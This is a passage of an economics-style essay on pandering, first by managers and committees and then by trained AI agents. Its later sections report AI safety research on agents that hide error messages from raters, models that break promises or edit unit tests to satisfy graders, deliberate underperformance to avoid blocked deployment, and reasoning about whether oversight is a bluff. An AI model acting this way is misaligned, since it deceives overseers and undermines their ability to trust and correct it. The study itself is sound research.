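Edmans, Fang and Lewellen consider two less troubling explanations. One is that boards timed vesting to coincide with a lack of good projects, but the result held when the researchers counted only shares and options granted at least two years earlier. The other is that executives were cutting waste. Costs and sales growth might then have improved too, but neither changed. This is only indirect evidence against the second explanation, since an executive could cut bad projects without improving anything else.

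*The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) points out that it is difficult to show that such cuts reduce long-term value. A 2022 paper by Edmans, Fang and Huang did find long-term losses, though *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* describes them as modest.

### Investing because the shares are overpriced

Investors in Brandenburger and Polak's model value firms correctly given what they know. If investors are systematically too optimistic, managers may have a reason to invest in projects that lose money. Suppose the market overprices a firm by 20% at first, but by an average of only 10% when shareholders sell. A project that costs $1 and is really worth 91 cents then breaks even for those shareholders. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, call investing in such projects catering.

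One study used unusually high accruals, which are earnings reported but not yet received in cash, as a sign that a firm was overpriced. Earlier research had found that shares in such firms tend to do badly later. Across 31,659 yearly observations of US firms from 1963 to 2000, a one-standard-deviation rise in unusual accruals was associated with extra investment equal to about 7% of the average. Overpriced firms might invest more because they can raise money cheaply by issuing shares, but the effect was still 5% among firms that issued none.

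The effect was about twice as strong in firms that spent heavily on research, which are harder to value. It was about 50% stronger in firms whose shares changed hands often, consistent with the catering theory's prediction that the effect is stronger when shareholders plan to sell soon. Firms that invested unusually heavily also had lower share returns afterwards. Polk and Sapienza acknowledge that these lower returns could reflect lower risk rather than earlier overpricing, because any test for mispricing has to assume a correct price.

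### A fall in price that carried no news

Aghamolla, Fang and Fu used a 2003 scandal to test whether cuts in investment can inform investors, as their signalling model predicts. US regulators began investigating fund companies that had given favoured clients unfair trading advantages. Other investors withdrew their money, and the funds sold shares in firms that had nothing to do with the wrongdoing. If these funds held much of a firm's stock, a fall in its share price was more likely to be temporary.

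Aghamolla, Fang and Fu studied US firms from 2000 to 2006. When the implicated funds' holdings in a firm were one standard deviation higher, the firm was 16.4 percentage points more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts by cutting research. This is a large effect, since the average rate was 11.2%. Heavily exposed firms that beat forecasts by more than three cents a share showed no such link with research cuts, which the signalling model also predicts.

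Investors reacted more favourably to earnings announcements when firms had met their forecasts by cutting research, but only if the implicated funds had large holdings in those firms. These firms' shares also outperformed those of comparison firms over the next three years. This outperformance is weaker evidence for signalling, because prices often recover after forced selling and the comparison firms were more likely to have suffered lasting damage.

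*Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* (Tong and Zhang, 2024), however, finds that markets penalise firms for cutting research to meet short-term earnings goals, and that the penalty is larger for firms with sophisticated investors. Both results could be right if investors generally dislike such cuts but read them differently when a firm's share price has fallen for no good reason. Tong and Zhang's result also suggests that investors can see research spending more easily than the borrowing in Stein's model.

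Aghamolla, Fang and Fu also found that short-term pressure and signalling reinforce each other. In 2004, regulators made funds disclose their holdings every quarter instead of twice a year. Firms owned by the affected funds became more likely to meet forecasts by cutting research, especially if the scandal had hit their share price. CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025) argues that executives' pay cycles matter far more than how often firms report. The 2004 rule applied to investors' reporting rather than firms', but it suggests that reporting schedules can matter too.

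### Learning from the share price

Investment can follow share prices without managers pandering. *The Stock Market and Investment* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) sets out four theories of why investment follows share prices. In one, prices merely predict what firms would have done anyway, and in another, managers use prices as a source of information.

Suppose a manager thinks an acquisition has a 60% chance of creating value. The share price falls when the news gets out, and such reactions correctly identify good and bad deals 75% of the time, independently of what the manager knows. The chance that the deal will create value drops to 0.15/0.45, or 33%, so the manager should cancel it. A manager who cared only about the share price would cancel it too.

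Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2015) point out that managers can learn from investors even if the managers know more overall. Investors may know more about particular things, such as demand for a product or how well two companies would fit together. On 20 November 2000, Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% on news that it might buy Quaker Oats, and they fell another 2% the next day. The board rejected the deal that evening, and the shares then rose 8%. The directors may have rejected the deal because the fall in the share price convinced them it was poor, or just because they wanted the price to recover.

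Managers who learn from share prices can overinvest even when nobody panders. In a model by Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, a speculator who sells on bad news may lose money if the manager notices the price fall and cancels the bad project, because cancelling it raises the firm's value. Speculators therefore trade less on bad news than on good news, so share prices reflect too little of the bad news.

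Two findings support the view that managers learn from share prices. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang cite a 2005 study by Luo, in which firms were more likely to cancel acquisitions after a bad market reaction, particularly where managers had more to learn from investors. They also cite a 2007 study by Chen, Goldstein and Jiang, who found that investment follows share prices more closely when prices contain more information that managers lack. A manager who only wanted a high share price would have less reason to care about the information it contained.

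Cao, Goldstein, He and Zhao studied how investors reacted when firms discussed plans to invest in AI or green technology. Their data include 48,181 disclosures about AI from 4,568 firms. Firms invested more after good reactions and less after bad ones. They responded more strongly to bad reactions when outsiders knew more about the technology, and firms that used the feedback performed better in the long run. Both of these results favour the view that firms were learning from investors. But Morck (2024), in *Feedback on Emerging Corporate Policies*, cautions that share prices affect investment and expected investment also affects share prices, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

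The evidence for pandering varies in how well it rules out learning:

| Evidence | How well it separates pandering from learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question about the 16% project | Well, but only for stated intentions | The project's return is the same in every case |
| Listed and private firms | Partly | Learning should make listed firms more responsive, but the two groups differ in other ways |
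| Shares about to vest | Well | Vesting dates set years earlier say little about today's projects |
| Investment by overpriced firms | Poorly | Managers may share investors' optimism |
| The 2003 fund scandal | Fairly well | The selling carried no news about the firms, though some managers may not have known that |

The evidence from overpriced firms is the hardest to interpret. Low returns later suggest that investors were too optimistic, but not that managers knew it at the time. A manager who believed the share price would make the same bad investment in good faith. The effect is stronger in firms whose shares are heavily traded, which is some evidence against good faith, since an honest manager has no reason to care how soon shareholders will sell. But heavily traded shares may also be the most overpriced, which could explain the stronger effect.

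The vesting study is the best evidence from actual decisions that a manager's stake in the current share price affects investment. It doesn't show whether the managers were pandering, because their own information may also have suggested that the projects they cut were poor.

### Committees on the record

Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee have reputations to protect. Until 1993, the Federal Reserve published each member's vote but not the discussion. Once members knew that outsiders would read what they said, they had more reason to prepare, but also to avoid looking foolish.

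*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) describes attempts to tell these effects apart. Meade and Stasavage (2008) and Swank and colleagues (2008) both found that discussion changed after the decision to publish, but they used the same data to support different models of career concerns. Hansen and colleagues (2015) analysed the transcripts with machine learning and found that discussions became more scripted, and that younger members, whose careers depended more on their reputations, began to speak more like the chairman.

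More scripted remarks could mean that members prepared more carefully, or that they stopped thinking aloud. Younger members also came to sound more like the chairman, which points more clearly to conformity because better preparation alone would not obviously have that effect. But a member can borrow the chairman's language and still hold a different view. A sharper test would compare what members said in meetings with opinions they had recorded privately beforehand.

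The transcripts may also leave out the most candid conversations. Alan Greenspan, a former Federal Reserve chairman, worried that publication would drive honest discussion into informal meetings beforehand. If it did, the official discussion could become more scripted even if members still shared what they knew.

### Experiments with known signals

Laboratory researchers can give people private information and see whether they act on it. Graham and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Bhojraj and Libby in which managers whose firms were about to issue shares chose projects they believed would maximise short-term earnings and the share price rather than total cash flow. Learning can't explain this result, because the managers chose against their own beliefs about the projects.

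Fehrler and Hughes tested career concerns in committees of two. The members vote on whether to change the status quo, and a change requires both votes. The two options are equally likely to be right. Able members know the right answer, while the others have only an imperfect signal. Before voting, members can tell each other their signals and how able they are. An evaluator then learns the right answer and estimates each member's ability, and members are rewarded according to those estimates.

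If the evaluator sees only the group's decision, members share the same interest and have no reason to hide anything. If the evaluator also sees the discussion and the votes, less able members pretend to be able. They avoid changing their minds, because able members never need to, and so vote for their own signal even when a colleague's information makes it more likely to be wrong.

For example, suppose half of all members are able and the rest receive a correct signal 60% of the time, so that signals are right 80% of the time overall. These numbers are not from the experiment, but Fehrler and Hughes's formulas then give the following error rates:

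| The evaluator sees | Errors when the status quo is right | Errors when change is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decision | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The discussion and the votes | 4% | 36% | 20% |

In the experiment, committees did make more mistakes when the evaluator saw everything. Less able members ignore relevant evidence and stick to the signals they have already announced, because switching would look like admitting a mistake. In Scharfstein and Stein's herding, the second manager also ignores relevant evidence to protect a reputation, but does so by dropping their own signal to copy the first.

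Committees made about as many mistakes when evaluators could see individual votes but not the discussion as when the discussion was public. This contradicts an important prediction of the theory, that evaluators can safely see individual votes as long as the discussion stays private. The Federal Reserve's practice before 1993 may therefore have offered less protection against career concerns than the theory suggests.

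The evaluators adjusted their opinions in the right direction after each piece of information, but rated committee members too highly. When the discussion was private, most members chose the vote that served them best given the evaluators' actual opinions. The evaluators' errors may therefore help explain why keeping the discussion private failed to protect the committees' decisions.

When everything was public, many members did not make the choice that would have earned them the most. They were also more truthful in open discussion than the theory predicts, perhaps because some people dislike lying even when it pays. Their honesty was not enough to prevent worse committee decisions, and it still varied greatly with how much the evaluator could see.

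## Whether models of managers apply to trained AI agents

The managers and committee members described so far knew how they would benefit if others thought well of them. An AI agent owns no shares and has no job to lose, so the models apply to it only if something in its training has the same effect as those motives.

| Models of managers | AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Today's share price | The score the grader gives | A price follows investors' estimates, but a score can follow any rule |
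| The manager's career | Whether developers deploy, retrain or drop the model | The model may not care |
| The market's prior | Raters' opinions, or what a reward model learned from them | A reward model stays the same until somebody updates it |
| The private signal | Files, error messages and test results the grader never sees, or knowledge stored in the model | The model may hold knowledge it can't use |
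| The delayed result | Whether the code still works months later | The result often arrives after training has ended |

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls delegation to AI systems structurally equivalent to the agency problems economists study. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) borrows from criminology more cautiously, using it to suggest hypotheses about reward hacking without claiming that machines are offenders. Similar caution seems right for models of managers, because economists' conclusions about agents depend heavily on each model's assumptions, as *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* warns. In Bebchuk and Stole's model, for instance, managers switch from investing too little to investing too much once investors can see the amount invested.

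### A rater who sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model the gap in information directly. The agent sees everything that happens, $s$. The human rater sees only some observations, $o(s)$, and forms a belief $B$ about what happened. If $G$ is the true value of the work, the rater scores it as

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\left[G(s')\right],$$

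the average value of everything that might have produced those observations. Training on the ratings then maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

In one example, an agent installing software can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Suppose the user thinks a log without errors means an 80% chance that the installation succeeded. A failed installation then scores 0 if the error is visible and 0.8 if the agent hides it, though the software is broken either way.

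Lang and colleagues prove that if the observations contain no random noise and such training produces an agent worse than the best possible one, the agent makes at least one of two mistakes. It may make the rater overestimate its work, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or it may give up some real performance to look good, which they call *overjustification*. Both mistakes have counterparts among managers, since Stein's managers inflate their earnings and Bebchuk and Stole's strong firms overinvest to prove their strength.

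The gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ closes if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves. The agent in the two-repair example still pandered to a rational engineer who knew how agents behave, because reinforcement learning usually compares responses from the same agent. The engineer always scores A above B, so training makes A more likely even when the test pointed to B. A single response can't change what the engineer expects of the agent, just as a single manager can't change what investors expect of managers in general. If a developer instead trained two complete agents and kept the one with the higher average score, the engineer's scores would favour the honest one.

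### The argument for transfer

The case for applying the manager models to AI agents has three premises:

1. The agent has usable information that its grader lacks.
2. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether or not the agent wants approval.
3. What the agent learned persists when the grader is absent or changes.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to produce pandering during training, but the problem would reach people who use the finished system only if premise 3 also held.

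### Information the agent can use

Premise 1 is easy to accept for an agent with tools. Such an agent may read thousands of lines of logs and return a paragraph, leaving the grader about as well informed as a shareholder reading an annual report. The premise is harder to accept for knowledge stored inside a model.

*Inside-Out* (2025) tests whether language models encode more facts than they express, using 1,000 generated answers to each question. In extreme cases, a model's internal states ranked the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model almost never gave it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer* (2026) describes a model that answered yes every time it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and was right half the time. Its internal states contained a more accurate judgment, which was lost at the last step before the answer. A model that can't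 use the information in its internal states to answer isn't suppressing that information to please anyone, even if answering yes every time looks like a wish to agree.

The grader may also know much of what the agent knows, particularly if the two are similar models. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own internal states predict the correctness of its answers better than another model's states do. On ordinary sets of questions, the model's own states gave no clear advantage. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the model's own states were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

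That is a small edge, but the study measured only the information models had on reading a question, before they had done any work. An agent that has just run a test has the result, which its grader would lack however similar the two are. The test still has to be accurate enough to outweigh the grader's prior.

### Which motives training can produce

Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed the behavioural selection model to predict what will drive a system's behaviour after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the method, in which researchers draw a graph of what the system's actions cause. The model calls a computation inside the system that influences those actions a *cognitive pattern*. For example, a repair leads to a score, the score changes the system's weights, and the change gives more influence to whatever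 pattern chose the repair. The patterns most likely to survive are those whose actions do most to keep them in place.

Very different patterns can do equally well in training. Suppose the naive engineer has trained three agents, all of which always install A, so their training records are identical. One is a *fitness-seeker*, whose goal is the score itself or something closely tied to being selected. Another is a *schemer*, whose long-term goal is something else, such as power, but which has to get through training first. The last is a *kludge*, a bundle of narrower habits, one of which is to repair whatever is blamed in the bug report.

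So premise 2 doesn't require the agent to want approval. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* follows economists' treatment of firms in requiring only that the agent behave *as if* it were maximising a mixture of the grader's score and the developer's real goal.

However, training can only strengthen behaviour that the agent tries. In the earlier calculation, an agent that went against its test 20% of the time did so 93% of the time after strong training ($\beta = 10$). If it had started at one time in 10,000, the same formula would give only about 0.5%. In practice, a training run with 1,000 such cases would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of including even one example to reward. This limit probably protects more against elaborate cheating than against pandering, since Wu and colleagues found that agents often accept a user's mistaken diagnosis.

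### Scores, careers and fitness-seekers

Mallen describes several kinds of fitness-seeker in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). A reward-on-the-episode seeker tries to score highly on its current task, much as a manager about to sell shares wants a high price today. A deployment influence-seeker tries to become the system that developers deploy, and will accept a lower score to do so. Its motive is closer to a manager's career concerns. A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the rewards that follow its current action. It acts just like the reward-on-the-episode seeker when a task gives a single score at the end, as is usual for language models, but the two can act differently if developers score steps separately.

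Developers could help distinguish these motives with *honest tests*, in which they truthfully offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that developers will retrain it for accepting. An influence-seeker should decline, because it would lose its position if it accepted. The influence-seeker resembles Prat's inspector, who makes whatever decision the owner expects an able inspector to make.

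But the agent may not believe the offer, and repeating the test could make matters worse. If developers keep retraining an agent until it declines the offer, they may end up with an influence-seeker, or with a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust honest tests. Mallen presents these as idealised types and expects real systems to have mixed motives.

### When the grader is gone

In Stein's model, a manager who no longer plans to sell shares stops borrowing from next year's earnings, because the incentive to do so is gone. Premise 3 is that trained agents differ in this respect, and whether it holds depends on which motive training produced.

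A kludge that learned to install A would keep installing it when nobody was scoring. A reward-seeker's behaviour depends on how it treats the possibility that it is still in training. Suppose it also cares about fixing the bug, and values one point of score as much as one working repair. When its test points to B, installing A would earn 0.40 more from the naive engineer but is 0.26 less likely to work. If the agent weighs these by the chance that the engineer is scoring, it panders only when that chance is above about 40%. An agent that *conditions* on being in training, in Redwood Research's term, acts as if the engineer were scoring however unlikely that seems, so it would pander even if the chance were 1%.

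Training gives conditioning agents some advantage, because other agents may try less hard when they wrongly think nobody is scoring them. That advantage may be slight if training tasks never look as realistic as real use. If an agent becomes sure that no reward exists, it is unclear what seeking reward would mean. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that the agent might fall back on other motives, or reflect on what it wants and reach an unpredictable answer.

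If the grader changes instead, the reward-seeker adjusts but the kludge does not. Redwood Research sees this as an opportunity, since developers might redirect a reward-seeker with a few training examples, or just by describing the new scoring rule if the agent trusts them. The agent would then still attend to the grader but no longer prefer A.

Premise 3 is therefore the weakest part of the argument. An agent that scores well in training could have a habit that lasts, a motive to please whoever is grading it, or a motive that fades when it thinks no one is watching.

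### Self-interest and competence

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the economics and law of agency to AI. Kolt doubts that incentive schemes will carry over, because they rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who write that robots "maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Developers could try to build in self-interest so that rewards would work, but this might create the conflict that incentive schemes are meant to solve.

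Kolt is surely right that stock options would not motivate a coding agent. But in the manager models, self-interest serves only to explain why managers maximise the share price. If training has made an agent choose high-scoring actions, the calculations are the same, and Lemley and Casey's remark describes that situation rather well. Unlike a salary, a grader's score also changes the agent's weights, so it can affect the behaviour of an agent that wants nothing. In the published version of the article, Kolt (2026) says there is limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest.

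Kolt's second objection, that AI agents often fail because they aren't competent whereas human agents often fail because of their motives, is harder to answer. When a customer-service agent misstates company policy in response to an unfamiliar question, there is no bad motive to correct. The unfixed bugs and unexamined diagnoses described earlier support this objection, and better incentives at the time of use would not have supplied the missing skill.

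Still, some failures look like attempts to score well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively describes a general tendency in current models towards "apparent-success-seeking", or trying to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other goals. An agent that fails because it is pandering should do better when it expects results to count, whereas an incompetent agent should fail regardless of who is scoring. Pandering and incompetence can also combine, because an agent may lack a skill that training never rewarded.

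### An agent that adopts the intended goal

Training may simply produce an agent that wants to fix bugs. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* notes that language models learn early, from vast amounts of human writing, what concepts like helpfulness and honesty mean. A model can understand helpfulness without caring about it, but learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape the model's motives.

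The naive engineer rewards the intended goal less, giving an average of 0.55 to an agent that follows its test and 0.70 to one that always installs A. If only one task in a hundred has a misinformed grader of this kind, the overall difference shrinks to 0.0015, so training would only weakly favour replacing a generally helpful motive. On those tasks, though, training still favours A just as strongly. An agent that is sincerely helpful nearly everywhere but defers to its grader on a few kinds of question seems at least as plausible as one that seeks reward everywhere, and harder to notice.

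Developers can try to remove the conflict through *inoculation prompting*, which means explicitly asking for the high-scoring behaviour during training. If the engineer tells the agent to install whichever repair will earn the best rating, an agent that installs A is following instructions. Without that instruction, it should go back to following its test. The method relies on the agent drawing the right lesson, but Redwood Research considers it promising and suggests adding some training without the instruction where developers trust the scores.

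### A grader that never adjusts

Unlike Stein's investors, a fixed reward model does not adjust for inflated results, so theories of rational markets might seem largely irrelevant to it.

A simple discount wouldn't remove the incentive, however. Suppose a developer finds that scores are 0.1 too high on average and subtracts 0.1 from all of them. A now scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2. Training responds to the difference between them, which hasn't changed, so it still favours A. Discounting fails for the investors in Stein's model for the same reason.

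The missing allowance does mean that agents can fool the grader as well as pander to it, and the two failures need different checks. The agent that hides error messages scores 0.8 for installations that failed, so a developer will catch it by comparing scores with results. That comparison would not catch the agent that always installs A, because its scores match its results. The developer also has to find out what would have happened with B.

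### What developers can do that shareholders cannot

Share prices have to follow the evidence, but a developer can commit to any scoring rule. An agent that puts 90% of its weight on the score and 10% on whether the bug goes away would always install A for the rational engineer and succeed 70% of the time. If the developer committed to giving both repairs the same score, the agent would follow its test and succeed 80% of the time. It would still follow its test if A scored up to 0.03 more than B, or B up to 0.09 more than A. But the agent can't learn anything from equal scores, so its concern for fixing the bug would have to come from somewhere else.

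Commitment also helps when an overseer should not see an agent's decisions. Prat's factory owner wants to look at the inspector's decisions after promising not to, but a developer can write a scoring program that receives only results. That would reassure an agent that cares about its score, but perhaps not an influence-seeker, which would expect developers to read its work before deciding whether to deploy it.

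Developers can often inspect the scoring rule as well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* uses this to predict where an agent will misdirect its effort. For each quality $i$, let $w_i$ be its real importance, $r_i$ the weight the grader gives it, and $\lambda$ the share of the agent's behaviour that the grader drives. The distortion index is

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda).$$

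Suppose accuracy, pleasantness and ease of maintenance matter in the proportions 60, 20 and 20, while the grader weights accuracy and pleasantness equally and ignores maintenance. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the indices are 0.9 for accuracy, 1.9 for pleasantness and 0.4 for maintenance. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the agent spends 33% of its effort on pleasantness and 1% on maintenance, when the ideal is 9% for each. However, developers can calculate the index only for qualities they have thought of. They also have to estimate $\lambda$ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, and an agent that always suspects evaluation would make that comparison unreliable.

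Developers' greatest advantage over researchers who study managers is probably that they can rerun a case. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen had to rely on vesting dates set years earlier, because they couldn't put the same chief executive through the same quarter twice. A developer can give an agent the bug and the test result 1,000 times, telling it in half the runs that the engineer's opinion will set the score and in the other half that the result will. If the agent were equally likely to choose A under both rules, how often it chose A would rarely differ between the two halves by more than about six percentage points.

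Such experiments work only if the agent believes what developers tell it. Redwood Research argues that developers should describe rewards honestly, at least in a marked section of the prompt, because agents that keep learning during use may discover past lies and stop trusting later descriptions. This distrust would weaken honest tests and make reward-seekers harder to redirect. In the two-repair experiment, the developer can avoid lying by actually scoring half the runs on opinion and half on results.

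## Evidence that AI systems act on beliefs about their graders

To find out whether an AI system panders to its grader, researchers need to change only what it believes about the grader. The easiest way is to describe the scoring rule in the prompt, but a capable model may think the description is a test. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give some hand-picked examples, including a model that decided to follow users' preferences rather than a grader's because it expected graders to reward that choice. Anyone who saw only the model's answer would have thought it was loyal to users.

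### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and meeting transcripts, in which an authority prefers one style of Python code. The authorities were the automated grader that scores OpenAI's models in training, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European Union law. The preferences concerned three choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at them. The documents never showed a model following anyone's preference, so a model could not learn to do so by imitation.

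In an early version of the experiment, each set of documents described only one authority. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, because they took one authority's preference as a sign of another's (belief transfer). The results therefore could not show which authority a model was trying to please.

Setting the grader against a second authority, and reversing their preferences in a second copy of the model, solves this. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, then

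$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions; users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops; users: comprehensions}).$$

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model can no longer choose the grader's style believing that users want it too. A general preference for comprehensions raises both rates, so it cancels out of the gap.

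The gap measures only whether the grader has more influence than the other authority. A model that sees no reason to care what executives think about quotation marks could show a large gap even if it only mildly wants to please its grader. The documents also gave models some reason to think the grader's style was better, such as a claim in one that code with comprehensions passes 96% of quality checks. This hardly matters when neither style is correct, but if one answer were right, a model might follow the grader because it reasonably trusts the grader's judgment.

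To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by a gap of 81 points. On three other kinds of task, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader, but the unmodified model leaned further towards it. The method therefore detected the effect of the training but not the motive the researchers were trying to instil. This makes changes in the gap more informative than its size in any one model.

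### Three stages of evidence from o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities. All four came before any safety training. The researchers made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding tasks.

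On average, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew between the first checkpoint and the last. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was weaker on a set of ordinary programming exercises, where the probability of growth was only between 0.60 and 0.81. On coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, the grader's advantage over users had probably shrunk.

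In a second experiment, the documents were about honesty instead of style. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the model a coding task that it could finish only with a certain file-editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made and then broke this promise, in about 300 runs per cell.

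| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before this finetuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the belief that graders reward finishing changed little. Nearly all the difference came from the belief that they reward honesty. A plausible explanation is that the late checkpoint already expected graders to want finished tasks. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than before the finetuning, perhaps because so many documents about honesty had made them more attentive to promises. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern, with a small difference early in training and a large one later.

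In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, even if the agent finishes the task. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, that honest behaviour would fail them, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. The checkpoint clearly chose the grader over the developer, but this is not quite the same as the choice between two repairs. It broke its promise to get the work done, whereas the agent that installs A gives up a repair that would probably work. The experiment shows that a belief about the grader can outweigh an obligation, but not that it can outweigh evidence about which action will succeed.

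### Models that had learned to cheat

As an independent check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Unit tests determined the reward, and both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap for comprehensions in each model and in the original model Redwood had started from, averaging over the three rival authorities.

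| Model | Original | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

None of the documents mentioned the cheats these models had learned. A model that had only learned a habit of editing test files would have no reason to change its loops, so the larger gaps suggest that training had produced a broader interest in what graders reward. Redwood also had the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5. But the documents were all about OpenAI's graders and executives, who may have little relevance to a model from another company.

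### Could the late checkpoint just have a better memory?

Later o3 checkpoints mentioned the invented documents more often in their reasoning, even when they reasoned at the same length. They might follow the grader more only because they remember its preferences more often. To test this, Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference and did not confuse the authorities. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. However, on ten of the tasks, this filter removed about 99% or more of the early checkpoint's answers, so the result depends on few cases. When the researchers asked directly about the preferences, all four checkpoints recalled them about equally well.

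A model with more training in programming may also associate code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. The gap also grew on tasks about subjects such as sabotage and false reporting, which is some evidence against this explanation, although the model still had to write code in all of them.

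The trend also comes from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method gave reliable results, so a large gap is easier to interpret than a small one. If the method found no gap in a new model, the model might be indifferent to its grader, or the documents might have failed to change its beliefs.

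### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, published in March 2026, examines what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same training run. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Here it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the oversight or never decides whether it is in a test.

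The share of samples with explicit suspicion that the task was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests during the run, and stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs the model metagamed more while writing about as much as before. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader to read.

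This reasoning did not consistently affect behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, it considered more and more ways the environment might reward it, but its rate of misaligned actions ended about where it had started. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's reasoning does not directly reveal why it took those actions. The increase in metagaming therefore shows that the model thought about graders more often, but only an experiment that changes its beliefs about them can show whether those thoughts altered its choices.

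In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has a reason to do something close to suppressing private information. Before answering questions, it learns that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above some threshold. It may then deliberately get some questions wrong that it could answer correctly. As training went on, the model reasoned more about being evaluated in this version of the test, but not in the version where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Between the end of capability training and the release of o3, the rate of misaligned actions in this test rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model that deliberately fails is responding to how others will judge it, but its motive is closer to a manager's concern about keeping a job than to a desire for approval, since it aims for a low score.

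Later training, which included alignment training, had uneven effects on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, the rate fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test with the deployment threshold, it more than doubled, from 23.5% to 54.5%. In the test about falsifying logs, it dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its metagaming thoughts.

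One objection to the concept of metagaming is that a model has to guess at things outside the scenario to do good work, because a prompt rarely states everything its author wants. A human contractor who receives an odd request would also wonder who wrote it and how the client will check the result. OpenAI agrees that metagaming is not harmful in itself. An agent choosing between the two repairs might think about its engineer at length and still install the repair its test supports.

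Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of public ChatGPT conversations. These figures include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

### A reward for disobeying

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, similar to the one in which a model returned 4 when a user asked for an odd number. Here the prompt includes a tag offering reward for an odd number, though giving one would violate the model's instructions. Checkpoints from late in o3's capability training followed the tag more often than early checkpoints or the released model did.

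The late checkpoint followed the hint if the tag labeled it a "score" or a "grade" but ignored it if the tag labeled it a "cost" or a "loss", so it was not just copying whatever the tag suggested. It also worked out a hint written in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. A warning that humans would review its reasoning didn't stop it entirely. In one case it decided that the warning was a bluff because there would be too much data for anyone to check.

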